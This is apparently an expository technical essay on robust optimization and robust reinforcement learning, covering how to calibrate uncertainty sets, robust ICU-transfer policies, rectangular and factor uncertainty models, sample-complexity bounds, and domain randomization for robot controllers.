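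A variance penalty also penalizes unexpectedly good outcomes. Take an asset that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. It can never do worse than one that always pays 0, yet at δ = 0.5 the mean-variance formula gives it a value of 5 − 6.25 = −1.25, so an investor using the formula would reject it. A robust investor would not make this mistake, since no distribution over 0 and 10 has a negative mean. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016), which derives a similar variance expansion, notes that for portfolios the robust formulation penalizes only the downside. The robust formulation is also easier to solve, because subtracting a variance penalty can turn a well-behaved problem into one with many local optima.

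### Choosing the radius from data

A common method is to choose a radius large enough that the set contains the true distribution with 90% to 99% confidence. Gotoh and colleagues found that sets chosen this way can be very conservative. The confidence level does not depend on the reward, so the radius is the same whether the extra caution sacrifices almost none of the reward or nearly all of it.

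A performance guarantee can also hold when the true distribution lies outside the ambiguity set, because it requires only that the true expected loss be no higher than the computed worst case. Guo (2026) shows in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* that a radius chosen for the guarantee alone can therefore be smaller than one chosen to contain the true distribution, although it is valid only for the decision problem at hand.

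Guo measures the radius in Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. This allows for outcomes that aren't in the data, whereas a relative-entropy set around P̂ only allows the recorded outcomes to be reweighted. But the standard theoretical radius for Wasserstein sets shrinks very slowly when there are many uncertain quantities. With ten assets, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data.

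Gotoh and colleagues instead calibrate δ to the problem. For a range of doses, they estimate the mean and variance of the reward on new data with the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded observations to imitate new data sets. The decision-maker can then plot the mean against the variance and look for a point where reducing the variance further starts to lower the mean substantially. Gotoh and colleagues warn against choosing the dose with the highest estimated mean, because it often gives too little protection. In the investment example, that dose is 1/n, or 0.02 with 50 draws, and a larger dose would remove a good deal more variance with almost no loss in mean reward.

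More recent work fits other parts of the uncertainty set to data. *(Non-Parametric) Bootstrap Robust Optimization for Portfolios and Trading Strategies* (2025) builds confidence regions for the means and covariances of returns from resampled data, which avoids assuming that estimation errors are normally distributed, though someone still has to choose the confidence level.

The radius can also vary with circumstances. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a neural network to forecast the returns of 20 large American stocks and to widen the radius when its forecasts looked unreliable. Over 515 test days, the results were:

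| Method | Average radius | Annualized return | Worst month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the forecast | none | −25.2% | −17.4% |
| Fixed radius | 35.4 | 27.5% | −7.1% |
| Learned radius | 24.3 | 26.3% | −7.0% |

Robustness greatly increased the investor's returns, because the portfolio that trusted the forecasts traded on their errors. The learned radius was 31% smaller on average than the fixed one but didn't bring a higher return, so the larger fixed radius is unlikely to have reduced returns. The learned sets covered only 75.5% of the forecast errors, against a target of 90%, because training accepted lower coverage in exchange for better performance and a smaller radius. When Guo removed the part of the training that rewarded calibration, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost money.

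Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) change the shape of the set as well in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They use held-out data to find where a forecast puts too much or too little probability. Suppose a forecast gives a one-in-ten chance of an outage above some size, but such outages occur one time in five. The method stretches the upper end of the forecast to match and applies the same stretch to every distribution in the set. Without such a correction, a forecasting model of the wrong form stays some distance from the truth however much data arrive, and the radius cannot safely shrink below that distance. In a test on power outages, the method lowered regret, including for the most severe outages.

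### When the future differs from the calibration data

Better calibration doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In his study of learned centres and radii, Guo used split conformal calibration, which applies a radius predictor to a batch of practice problems, records how far each prediction fell short of the radius needed, and adds a margin that would have been enough in about 95% of them. He tested it on 25,000 problems in which a shop orders stock before knowing the demand. The calibrated sets contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.1% for bootstrap sets centred on the raw data, but the shop's average regret was 1.22 with the calibrated sets and 0.68 with the bootstrap sets.

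The extra regret came from the predictive models at the centre of the sets, not from the radius. In this problem the radius adds the same penalty to every order quantity, so the shop orders the same amount whatever the radius. A fixed radius more than twice as large also gave a regret of 1.22.

The 95% guarantee is an average over problems from the same source as the practice problems. Even within Guo's ordering test, coverage ranged from 84% to 98% depending on the type of demand and the amount of data. In another experiment, he changed the source. By an approximate measure of coverage, sets built around a neural network's forecasts contained the truth in 94.7% of problems similar to the training data, in 76.2% when an input was higher than any seen in training, and in 19.4% when he deliberately gave the model the wrong form. An extra safety margin raised the last figure only to 33.2%. Under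 the same misspecification, sets centred on the raw data reached 68.9%, which was still far short of the target.

A radius that adjusts as errors come in can recover from such changes. Over 1,500 time steps that included an abrupt change in conditions, a radius calibrated once covered the truth 59% of the time, compared with 95% for an adaptive one. The adaptive radius took 123 observations after the change to recover. An investor may be able to absorb the losses during that recovery, but a safety guarantee has to hold before the first accident, when there are no new errors to adjust to.

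Past data are also weak support for a safety guarantee because they can't show the benefit of protecting against a disaster that hasn't happened yet. A radius tuned for performance on those data shrinks wherever caution didn't improve results. The customary confidence levels don't solve this, since they also assume that the future resembles the data. Their wider sets may happen to cover some changes, but they lose more performance.

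A decision can also create conditions that the data don't cover. Raising a price changes the distribution of demand, and past sales describe demand only at the prices already tried. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) handles this with a radius made of two terms. The first reflects the limited number of observations. The second grows with the largest gap between any price the seller might choose and the nearest price already tried, so more sales data at the old prices doesn't reduce it.

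## When to move hospital patients to intensive care

A patient on an ordinary hospital ward can suddenly get worse and need an emergency transfer to the intensive care unit (ICU). Patients who are moved before this happens tend to do better, so a hospital may want to move the sickest ones early. But ICU beds are scarce, and most ward patients recover without one. *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) examines how sick a patient should be before a hospital transfers them early, given that it can only estimate the chances of recovery and decline from past records.

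Unlike the cargo planner, which decided once, the hospital decides about the same patient every six hours, so its problem is an MDP. The states are ten severity scores, from 1 (healthiest) to 10 (sickest). If the hospital waits, the patient moves to another score, stays at the same one, recovers and goes home, crashes, or dies, with probabilities that depend only on the current score. A transfer ends the process with a fixed reward. A recovery is worth 5,000 on the ward, 3,800 after an early transfer, and 3,200 after a crash, while a death is worth between 200 and 600. Recovery after an early transfer is worth less than recovery on the ward because it uses an ICU bed.

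Grand-Clément and colleagues used 174,632 records from a set of nearly 300,000 hospital stays at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. Of the patients who crashed, about 48% later died. In the model, the death rate after an early transfer is 0.09% for every score, which overstates how much early transfer helps the sickest patients. In the researchers' more detailed simulation of a whole hospital, the rate at score 10 is 6.84%.

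### The worst-case recursion

An ordinary MDP has a value V(s) for each state s, which is the most that the decision-maker can expect to earn from there on. These values satisfy the Bellman recursion

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P₀(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

where r(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a and the sum is the average value of the next state s′. In a robust MDP, Nature picks the worst distribution p from the set U(s,a) of plausible ones before the average is taken:

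V(s) = maxₐ min over p in U(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

A computer can solve either equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

In this example, a patient will either recover or crash within the next six hours. Allowing for the chance of death, a recovery is worth 5,000, a crash about 1,867, and an early transfer about 3,797. If the best estimate of the chance of a crash is 37%, waiting is worth 0.63 × 5,000 + 0.37 × 1,867, or about 3,841, so the nominal policy waits. If the chance could plausibly be as high as 39%, waiting could be worth only about 3,778, so the robust policy transfers the patient. If the 37% estimate is right, transferring loses 44, or about 1% of the value of waiting.

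The recursion handles one state at a time, which works only if Nature's choice in one state doesn't limit its choice in another. This assumption is called rectangularity. The uncertainty set then contains every combination of choices from the individual states' sets, just as a rectangle contains every combination of a horizontal and a vertical position. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) describes two versions. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, Nature chooses separately for each action in each state. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for each state, but the errors for different actions in the same state can be linked.

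The choice between s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets can greatly affect the return a policy can guarantee. In Grand-Clément's coin-tossing example, an s-rectangular set can require that exactly one of the two actions leads to the good state, so tossing the coin still guarantees half the maximum return. An (s,a)-rectangular set that contains both models also contains one where both actions lead to the bad state, so no policy can guarantee any return.

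Planners accept rectangularity largely because it makes the problem solvable. Goyal and Grand-Clément note that even finding the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard for general convex uncertainty sets.

### How the price can grow with the horizon

In a sequential problem, a small error in the model can do harm at every step. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that Nature can change the probabilities at each step by at most σ in total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. The price of robustness is then at most

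γσ/(1−γ)².

The proof is a chain of inequalities:

J(π_r; P₀) ≥ worst case of π_r ≥ worst case of π₀ ≥ J(π₀; P₀) − γσ/(1−γ)².

The first inequality holds because the nominal model belongs to the set, so the robust policy's value under that model is at least its worst-case value. The second holds because, by definition, no policy has a better worst case than the robust one. For the third, the worst-case model can at most move a probability of σ from the best next state to the worst at each step. The values of these states differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so the move lowers the policy's value by at most γσ/(1−γ). This loss can recur at every step, so the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ) times as large, or γσ/(1−γ)².

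At γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. The performance loss is at most about 10 when σ = 0.001, but when σ = 0.01 the bound is 99, which is almost uninformative. As a share of the largest possible return, the bound is γσ/(1−γ), or roughly the radius times the effective horizon. This share is less than 1% at γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.001.

The performance loss can come close to this bound when errors are small. Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 per step and, on the best estimate, never breaks down, so its value at γ = 0.99 is 100. If it could break down permanently with probability 0.001 at each step, its worst-case value is 91.0. A safe alternative that yields 0.911 per step is worth 91.1, so the maximin choice is the alternative, and the loss is 8.9. If the probability of a breakdown could be 0.01 per step, the machine's worst-case value falls to 50.3. The maximin choice is then a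 safe alternative that yields only 0.51 per step, and the loss is 49.

Worst-case risk also accumulates over a hospital stay. For the healthiest patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the chance of death within six hours is 0.08 percentage points above the estimate. An average stay lasts 90 hours, or 15 such steps, so a patient who remained at that score would face about 1.2 percentage points of extra risk in the worst case, compared with a death rate of 3.2% among all patients in the data.

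### Caution means more transfers

Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about the rewards and probabilities, the best nominal and robust policies each transfer every patient at or above a threshold severity score. The robust threshold is never higher than the nominal one. This is because only the consequences of waiting are uncertain in this model, while a transfer has the same value under every plausible set of probabilities. The worst case can only lower the value of waiting, so a patient worth transferring under at least one plausible set is also worth transferring under the worst one.

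With the hospital data, the nominal policy transfers patients from score 6 upwards and the robust policy from score 5. This one-point change raises the share of patients selected for transfer from 10.2% to 27.1%, because score 5 alone contains 16.9% of patients. The researchers advise hospitals to be "slightly more aggressive" when their estimates are uncertain, but this increase is large, and a finer score would allow a smaller one.

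To see the effect on a whole hospital, the researchers simulated arrivals, ICU beds and readmissions. They used three uncertainty sets, one that let the errors for each score vary separately and two that linked them. For each set, they ran the simulation with the transition probabilities that were worst for the single-patient reward, though others in the set could be worse for mortality. The table gives the change from the nominal model across all thresholds, followed by worst-case results for the robust policy.

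| Uncertainty set | Rise in mortality | Rise in length of stay | Mortality under robust policy | ICU occupancy under robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked errors, narrow margins | 18–23% | up to 2.5% | 5.11% | 74.0% |
| Linked errors, margins from simulated data | 40–50% | up to 5% | 5.83% | 76.7% |
| Separate errors for each score | 40–50% | up to 5% | 6.40% | 77.8% |

The first row implies that the robust policy's mortality would be about 4.2% if the estimates were right. Under the nominal model, lowering the threshold reduces mortality and length of stay, so the robust policy saves lives even when the estimates are right. Its drawback is that it fills more ICU beds by admitting patients who would have recovered on the ward.

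Transfers use ICU beds that other patients may need. When the simulated ICU is full and another patient suddenly deteriorates, the hospital sends the ICU patient closest to finishing their stay back to the ward. These patients had completed 75% to 85% of their ICU stay, and the simulation assigns them a readmission rate of 18.1%, compared with 16.9% for ward patients who finish their stay. Transferring patients with scores of 6 to 10 had little effect on occupancy or on these early discharges. The robust policy extends transfers by one more score. The single-patient model accounts for crowding only through the lower reward for a transfer, and its uncertainty set contains no scenario with unexpectedly high demand for beds.

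With a limit on occupancy, caution means transferring fewer patients rather than more. Suppose the hospital wants the lowest mortality it can achieve with average ICU occupancy below 72%. Under the nominal model, it transfers patients from score 5, but in the worst model of the narrowest set, this policy fills 74.0% of the beds. A hospital that must respect the limit throughout the set transfers from score 6 instead, with a worst-case occupancy of 71.9%. The robust threshold is now higher than the nominal one, and robustness increases mortality. In the paper's sensitivity tests, a policy with the same worst-case occupancy of 71.9% had a worst-case mortality of 5.73%, compared with 5.11% for transfers from score 5.

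The thresholds also depend on how the hospital values its beds. Raising the reward for recovery after an early transfer from 3,800 to 4,000, or lowering it to 3,600, changed the robust policy. Uncertainty about the rewards, which nobody can estimate from patient records, may therefore matter as much as uncertainty about the transitions.

### Are rectangular sets too pessimistic?

Hospitals usually check a model by varying its parameters at random. Grand-Clément and colleagues drew 20 sets of transition probabilities from the 95% confidence intervals. Mortality stayed within 8.8% of its nominal value, and in 12 of the 20 cases the hospital did better than expected. Random errors partly cancel each other, whereas in the worst case they all make the outcome worse.

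The main objection to rectangular sets is that their worst case is implausible. In the worst model with separate errors, every score's chance of recovery is at the bottom of its interval and every score's chance of death is at the top, a combination the researchers consider unlikely. They also distrust one result from the rectangular set, in which transferring the patients with scores 8 to 10 appeared to reduce ICU occupancy.

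As with the cargo weights, whether the objection holds depends on whether the errors share a cause. Chance errors in the estimates for different scores are nearly independent, but a new infection or a sicker population could raise the risk of death at every score. An uncertainty set meant to cover such changes should allow the errors to move together, but not in every combination.

Factor models do this by building all the transition probabilities from a few shared distributions. Goyal and Grand-Clément write

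P(s′|s,a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s,a) wᵢ(s′),

where each factor wᵢ is a probability distribution over next states and the weights uᵢ(s,a) are fixed, nonnegative and add up to 1. Nature can change the factors but not the weights. If two severity scores depend heavily on the same factor, a change that harms patients at one score must also affect patients at the other. With a single factor, every state and action has the same transition probabilities. With a separate factor for every state and action, the set can be as loose as an (s,a)-rectangular one.

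Nature still chooses each factor separately, which keeps the problem tractable. In each round of the recursion, Nature picks the worst distribution for every factor, and the decision-maker then picks the best action in every state given those distributions. Goyal and Grand-Clément prove that some optimal robust policy is deterministic. With s-rectangular sets, by contrast, the only optimal policies may be random ones, and a doctor may find it hard to justify choosing a patient's treatment at random.

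The hospital study used eight factors for its ten scores, the smallest number that could reproduce the estimates to within their confidence intervals. Its results are weak evidence about the benefit of linking errors. The narrow linked set gave every factor the smallest margin found for any score, which was less than a tenth of the margin for the sickest patients. It therefore reduced the size of the errors as well as linking them. The study notes that the worst models in all three sets are about equally far from the estimated probabilities. But the linked sets are centred on the eight-factor approximation, so part of that distance is approximation error, which was not chosen to do harm. The wider linked set raised mortality by 40% to 50%, about as much as the set with separate errors.

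### What the factor models saved

Goyal and Grand-Clément compared factor sets with s-rectangular sets more directly on two small problems. In one, the owner of a machine decides when to repair it as it wears out, with γ = 0.8. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient who moves among five states of health and may die, with γ = 0.95. Higher doses have lower rewards because they are more invasive. They limited the change in any one probability to τ and also capped the total change, much as the budget Γ does for cargo.

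In the table, rewards are percentages of the nominal policy's reward under the nominal model. Each gain is the robust policy's worst-case reward minus the nominal policy's worst-case reward over the same set of models.

| Problem | τ | Nominal reward, factor set | Worst-case gain, factor set | Nominal reward, rectangular set | Worst-case gain, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.05 | 100 | 0 | 99.28 | 0.16 |
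| Machine | 0.07 | 100 | 0 | 98.53 | 0.53 |
| Machine | 0.09 | 100 | 0 | 97.81 | 1.16 |
| Drug dose | 0.05 | 100 | 0 | 91.48 | 6.34 |
| Drug dose | 0.07 | 92.92 | 0.55 | 91.35 | 7.02 |
| Drug dose | 0.09 | 92.92 | 0.93 | 89.56 | 7.18 |

For the machine, the nominal policy already had the best worst case over the factor set, so the factor-based policy was identical to it and kept all of the nominal reward. At τ = 0.09, the rectangular policy lost 2.19 points and improved its worst case by 1.16.

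The drug problem is less favourable to factor models. Their performance loss jumps from zero to about 7 points between τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.07, as it did for the driver, but their worst-case reward improves by only about half a point. At τ = 0.07, the rectangular policy loses 8.65 points of performance and improves its own worst case by 7.02. A doctor who believed that the errors could vary separately in each state would have good reason to accept this loss.

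Goyal and Grand-Clément also tested the policies on 10,000 random models at each setting, and the factor-based policies always had the higher average reward. In the drug problem at τ = 0.09, when every probability could vary independently, they averaged 73.8% of the nominal reward, compared with 64.9% for the rectangular policies. These averages favour the factor-based policies if errors are random, but they don't measure protection against a coordinated error.

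Errors also did far more damage in the drug problem than in the machine problem. At τ = 0.05, the nominal policy's worst-case reward over the factor set was 94.4% for the machine and 50.3% for the drug dose. The two problems differ in several ways, including the effective horizon, which is 5 steps for the machine and 20 for the patient. Death is also permanent in the drug problem, whereas a broken machine can return to a better state.

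### Limiting how often the model can fail

Another way to restrain Nature is to limit how many parts of the model can be wrong. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) applies the budget Γ to states by allowing at most D of them to depart from their nominal probabilities and rewards. Each of these states can take any values in its own uncertainty set. Setting D to 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting it to the number of states gives the ordinary rectangular one.

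If states deviate independently, D can be much smaller than the number of states. For example, if each of 100 states has a 5% chance of deviating, the expected number of deviations is 5, and by the formula of Mannor and colleagues, there is at least a 99% chance that no more than 13 states will deviate. Setting D = 13 therefore protects the planner with that probability, and the worst case the planner must consider has at most 13 deviating states instead of 100.

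But when Nature must choose the deviating states in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even if each state's uncertainty set is just a line segment. The states share a limit on deviations, so the recursion can no longer treat them separately. The problem becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.

Mannor and colleagues avoid this by limiting the number of time steps at which the model deviates, and by letting the decision-maker see each deviation after it happens. The recursion then only has to track d, the number of deviations left. It values each action at the worse of two outcomes. Either the probabilities keep their nominal values and all d deviations remain, or the probabilities take their worst plausible values now and d − 1 deviations remain. The decision-maker chooses the action with the highest value. The policy can become less cautious as the deviations are used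 up.

Limiting the number of steps with deviations also makes the bound depend much less on the horizon. One deviation reduces performance by at most γσ/(1−γ), so D deviations reduce it by at most D times as much. By the same chain of inequalities, this also bounds the performance lost by requiring safety under every plausible model. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, three deviations give a bound of about 3 out of 100, compared with 99 for errors at every step. Limiting the number of states with deviations does not reduce the bound in the same way, since the process may visit one bad state repeatedly.

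The method suits rare, visible events, such as Mannor and colleagues' examples of a storm on a helicopter's route and a market crash. It suits the hospital less well because all ten rows of the hospital's transition probabilities are estimates, and each is probably a little wrong at every step. Even a visible event could exhaust the allowance quickly. Since each step is six hours, an epidemic that raised death rates for one week would use up 28 steps.

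## How much more data a robust policy needs

Robustness can also change how much data it takes to find a policy, an effect separate from the price of robustness. A planner who knows the nominal model only through samples has to learn the robust policy from them, and this can take fewer samples than learning an ordinary policy or far more.

In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) study a learner that can sample next states from a simulator of the nominal model, for any state and action, as often as it likes. The learner draws the same number of samples for each combination of the S states and A actions, uses the observed frequencies as its estimate of the nominal model, and runs the worst-case recursion from the hospital problem on that estimate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the radius σ is fixed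 in advance. The learner must find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible worst-case value from every starting state.

They measure the radius in two ways. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, so it runs from 0 to 1. Chi-square distance squares the relative change in each outcome's probability and averages the squares using the nominal probabilities, so it has no upper limit.

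| Problem | Total samples needed | Per state and action at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 10⁶/ε² |
| Robust, total variation | SA/((1−γ)²ε²) × the smaller of 1/(1−γ) and 1/σ | 10⁵/ε² at σ = 0.1 |
| Robust, chi-square, σ near 1 | SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 10⁸/ε² at σ = 1 |

These counts omit constants and logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both robust rows, so no algorithm could do much better on the hardest problems. With total variation, the robust learner never needs more samples than the ordinary one, and at σ = 0.1 it needs a tenth as many. With chi-square distance at σ = 1, it needs about a hundred times more.

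The two radii are on different scales. Starting from a fair coin, a chi-square radius of 1 allows a coin that always lands heads, while a total-variation radius of 0.1 allows at most a 60% chance of heads. But the larger set alone can't explain the difference, because under total variation the problem gets easier as the set grows.

### Why the shape of the set matters

Under total variation, Nature can always send the process to the worst state with probability σ, whatever the learner does. Let D be the gap between the guaranteed values of the best and worst states. One step adds at most 1 to this gap, and at most a share 1 − σ of it survives into the next step, so

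D ≤ 1 + γ(1−σ)D, which gives D ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1−σ)).

At γ = 0.99, the largest possible gap in value between next states, D, is 100 without robustness and about 9 at σ = 0.1. When the gap is smaller, mistakes about the next states' probabilities do less harm. In the proof by Shi and colleagues, the number of samples per state and action is about D/((1−γ)²ε²), so cutting D by a factor of ten cuts the data by the same factor.

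This saving depends on measuring accuracy in absolute units of reward. Suppose instead that the error must be at most 1% of the largest possible gap. The ordinary problem then requires ε = 1 and about 10⁶ samples per state and action, while the robust problem requires ε of about 0.1 and about 10⁷ samples, roughly ten times as many.

Chi-square distance limits relative changes in probability, which lets Nature make rare events much more likely. The probability of an event with nominal probability p can rise by up to √(σp(1−p)). Suppose the machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks down for good has a nominal breakdown probability of 1 in 10,000 per step. At σ = 1, Nature can raise this to about 1%, which lowers the machine's value from 99 to 50.

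The learner has to estimate p from samples, and the square root magnifies the error. Near p = 1/10,000, a small error in p changes the worst-case probability by about 51 times as much. Pinning down the worst-case probability as precisely as p itself therefore takes about 2,600 times as much data. Under total variation, the worst-case probability is simply p + σ, so errors in p are not magnified. (The overall ratio in the table is only about 100 because it compares the hardest problems of each kind, and for ordinary MDPs those involve more frequent events.)

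### Sets based on relative entropy

Relative entropy also lets Nature magnify rare events, and until recently the sample counts for it had large gaps. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, give lower bounds that cover every radius δ, along with tighter upper bounds. The answer depends on the horizon and on the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model, which we can call p_min. With γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.01, their results are roughly:

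| Radius δ | Samples per state and action |
|---|---|
| up to 0.0001 | 10⁶/ε², as for an ordinary MDP |
| 0.0001 to 1 | between 10⁶/ε² and 10⁸/ε², with upper and lower bounds up to 10 times apart |
| 1 to 4.6 | 10⁸e^δ/ε² |
| 4.6 and above | 100, whatever the accuracy |

At δ = 1, the amount of data needed is similar to that for chi-square robustness, and it then grows exponentially with the radius. Rarer events can increase it much further. If p_min is one in a million, the lower bound at δ = 1 is about 10,000 times the ordinary sample count.

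The sudden drop occurs at a radius of 4.6 because putting all the probability on an outcome with nominal probability p requires a relative entropy of log(1/p), which is about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Beyond that radius, Nature can choose any next state that the nominal model allows and make it certain. The exact probabilities then no longer matter, so the learner only has to find out which next states are possible, and about 1/p_min draws are enough to see the rarest one.

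Wang and colleagues also quote chi-square bounds that are sharper at small radii than the ones Shi and colleagues gave in 2024. Under these bounds, at σ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a robust policy needs between 2 and 11 times as many samples as an ordinary one, again up to constants and logarithms. Learning a policy that is robust over a small chi-square radius therefore takes much less data than learning one that is robust over a large radius.

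### Easy to learn and still a poor policy

Shi and colleagues write that robustness under total variation "comes almost for free", because a learner needs no extra samples to get close to the best robust policy. But that policy may perform badly when the nominal model is right, and their sample counts don't measure that.

At a total-variation radius of 1, the set contains every possible model. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that the learner then needs no samples. In the worst case, every action leads to the worst state, so the robust policy chooses the action with the largest immediate reward.

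Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to a state with no further reward. Another gives nothing now but leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. At γ = 0.99, the second action is worth 99 under the nominal model. The robust policy takes the first once σ passes about 0.91, and the price of robustness jumps from 0 to 98.9. The relative-entropy problem beyond δ = log(1/p_min) is easy for a similar reason. Each action is valued by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely, so an action with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster counts the same as one that always ends in disaster.

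### Errors that more samples cannot remove

In all these results, the radius of the set of models stays fixed as the number of samples grows. With enough data, the learner can find a nearly optimal policy for that radius, but the performance lost to robustness stays the same. Whether the set should shrink as data come in depends on the reason for using it.

If the only problem is a shortage of data, the performance lost to caution should shrink as data accumulates. A hospital that estimates a 37% chance of a crash from 100 records has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points. With 10,000 records, the standard error is 0.48 points, because sampling error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of records. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) build a method around this in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*. Their agent keeps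 a posterior over the transition probabilities and uses a quantile of the next state's value under that posterior instead of the average. A low quantile is cautious and a high one is optimistic. They prove that the resulting adjustment to the policy's value also shrinks as 1/√n, with n counting data points. The agent starts with low quantiles and raises them over time, especially for actions it has rarely tried, so that early caution doesn't prevent it from learning the best policy for the true environment.

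The other reason for a set is misspecification, where the process that generates the samples differs from the one in which the policy will operate. Running a wrong simulator a million more times gives a more precise estimate of the wrong model. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, separate the two kinds of error in a single formula. Their learner has N recorded runs from a source environment, such as a simulator or an outdated system, and K runs in the real one. Each run lasts H steps, and the two environments' transition probabilities differ by a distance of at most ν. Up to constants and logarithms, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most H times the smaller of

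√(SA/K) and Hν + √(S/(N/C + K/A)),

where C is larger when the source runs rarely visit the situations that matter in the real environment. The first expression is what the learner could achieve from real data alone. In the second, more source data shrinks the square root but leaves Hν untouched.

With H = 100 and ν = 0.001, the second expression leaves a shortfall of about 10, out of a maximum return of 100, even with unlimited source data. As with the horizon bound for robust MDPs, a small error per step adds up over many steps. The learner could do as well with about 100 real runs for each combination of state and action. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound that contains the same Hν term, so the limit applies to every method.

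They assume that the learner knows the bound ν and argue that some such knowledge is necessary. Earlier work on one-step problems had shown that no method that uses biased past data can be guaranteed to beat one that ignores them without any information about the bias. The bound has to come from tests on the real system or from expert judgement, since source data alone contain no information about it. A sensible radius therefore has one part that calibration can shrink as data arrive and another that stays until somebody checks the simulator against reality. More simulation doesn't eliminate the performance lost to the second part.

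### Learning while acting

A simulator that can start from any state is a generous assumption. A robot or a trading system usually has to reach a state to learn about it, and in training it may rarely reach the states that matter most in the worst case.

Lu and colleagues show how badly this can go with just two states. The good state pays 1 per step and the bad state pays nothing. In training, an agent that starts in the good state always stays there. From the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to lead back to the good one, but the agent never visits the bad state and so never finds out which. The uncertainty set allows a fall into the bad state with probability ρ. In longer versions of the problem, any learner's total worst-case shortfall over K runs of H steps is at least proportional to ρHK, which means that it never improves. With a simulator, the learner could query the bad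 state directly and solve the problem quickly. Making the bad state reachable in training with a probability of 2 to the power −H hardly helps, since the agent would need exponentially many runs to see it. (The agent's ignorance costs nothing under the nominal model, so the price of robustness would not reveal it.)

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure how much rarer a state can be in training than in the worst case. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state under the worst-case model by the probability under the nominal model, which generates the training runs, and take the largest ratio. If a state comes up in one training run in 10,000 but in one run in ten in the worst case, this maximum is at least 1,000. The number of training runs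 needed grows in proportion to the maximum, and their lower bound shows that this dependence is unavoidable. They also construct problems where the maximum grows exponentially with the number of actions.

Lu and colleagues found a case that avoids the problem. If no action in the worst state can guarantee any reward, the agent has nothing to learn about that state. With total variation, the number of samples needed is then about H²SA/ε² times the smaller of H and 1/ρ, and this number again decreases as the radius grows. The assumption fits a robot that is destroyed when it falls, but not one that could get up again if it knew how. To learn a robust policy, the second robot most needs practice in the fallen state.

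In one experiment on a small simulated problem, He and colleagues found that the ordinary policy's performance dropped sharply as they perturbed the test environment, while the robust policies were less sensitive. But the robust policies all outperformed the ordinary one only when the perturbation exceeded 0.6.

All these counts grow with the number of states, which rules out direct use on a robot with continuous joint angles. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, replace the table of states with a class of functions, such as neural networks. Their counts depend on how complex this class is relative to the robust recursion, not on S or A. Applying the recursion to any function in the class must give another function in the class. They also assume that the worst-case model never leads to a state that the nominal model rules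 out. For total variation, they need an additional assumption to guarantee this, and without it the number of samples can again grow exponentially.

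## Robot controllers trained for many simulators

A robot has too many possible positions and speeds to list in a table, so engineers often control it with a neural network that maps sensor readings to motor commands. They train the network by trial and error, a method called deep reinforcement learning, in a simulator where falls do no damage. The simulator is the nominal model, and its friction, masses and motor strengths never quite match those of the real robot. A common remedy is to train one controller on many simulators that differ in these quantities.

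*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) defines robust reinforcement learning as maximizing worst-case performance across a range of environments, but the most common method optimizes a different objective.

### Averages and worst cases

Domain randomization draws new physical parameters ξ for each training run from ranges that the engineer sets. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the objective as the expected value of J(π; ξ), so training maximizes the controller's average return over the simulators. The ranges resemble an uncertainty set, except that they come with a probability distribution over the simulators.

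Suppose a robot earns a reward equal to its speed v, but earns nothing if v exceeds a limit set by the floor, because it falls. The best estimate of the limit is 1, and the simulators' limits are spread evenly between 1 − w and 1 + w. A maximin controller runs at 1 − w, so its price of robustness is w. For w up to one third, the controller with the best average reward runs at the same speed, because going faster would lose more reward through falls than it gained. For larger w, it runs at (1 + w)/2. At w = 0.5 its speed is 0.75, compared with 0.5 under maximin, and it falls in a quarter of the simulators. At w = 1 its speed is 1, the best speed for the estimated limit, and it falls in half of them. Under averaging, a wider range can therefore lower the price of robustness, because the controller runs faster and falls in the simulators with the lowest limits.

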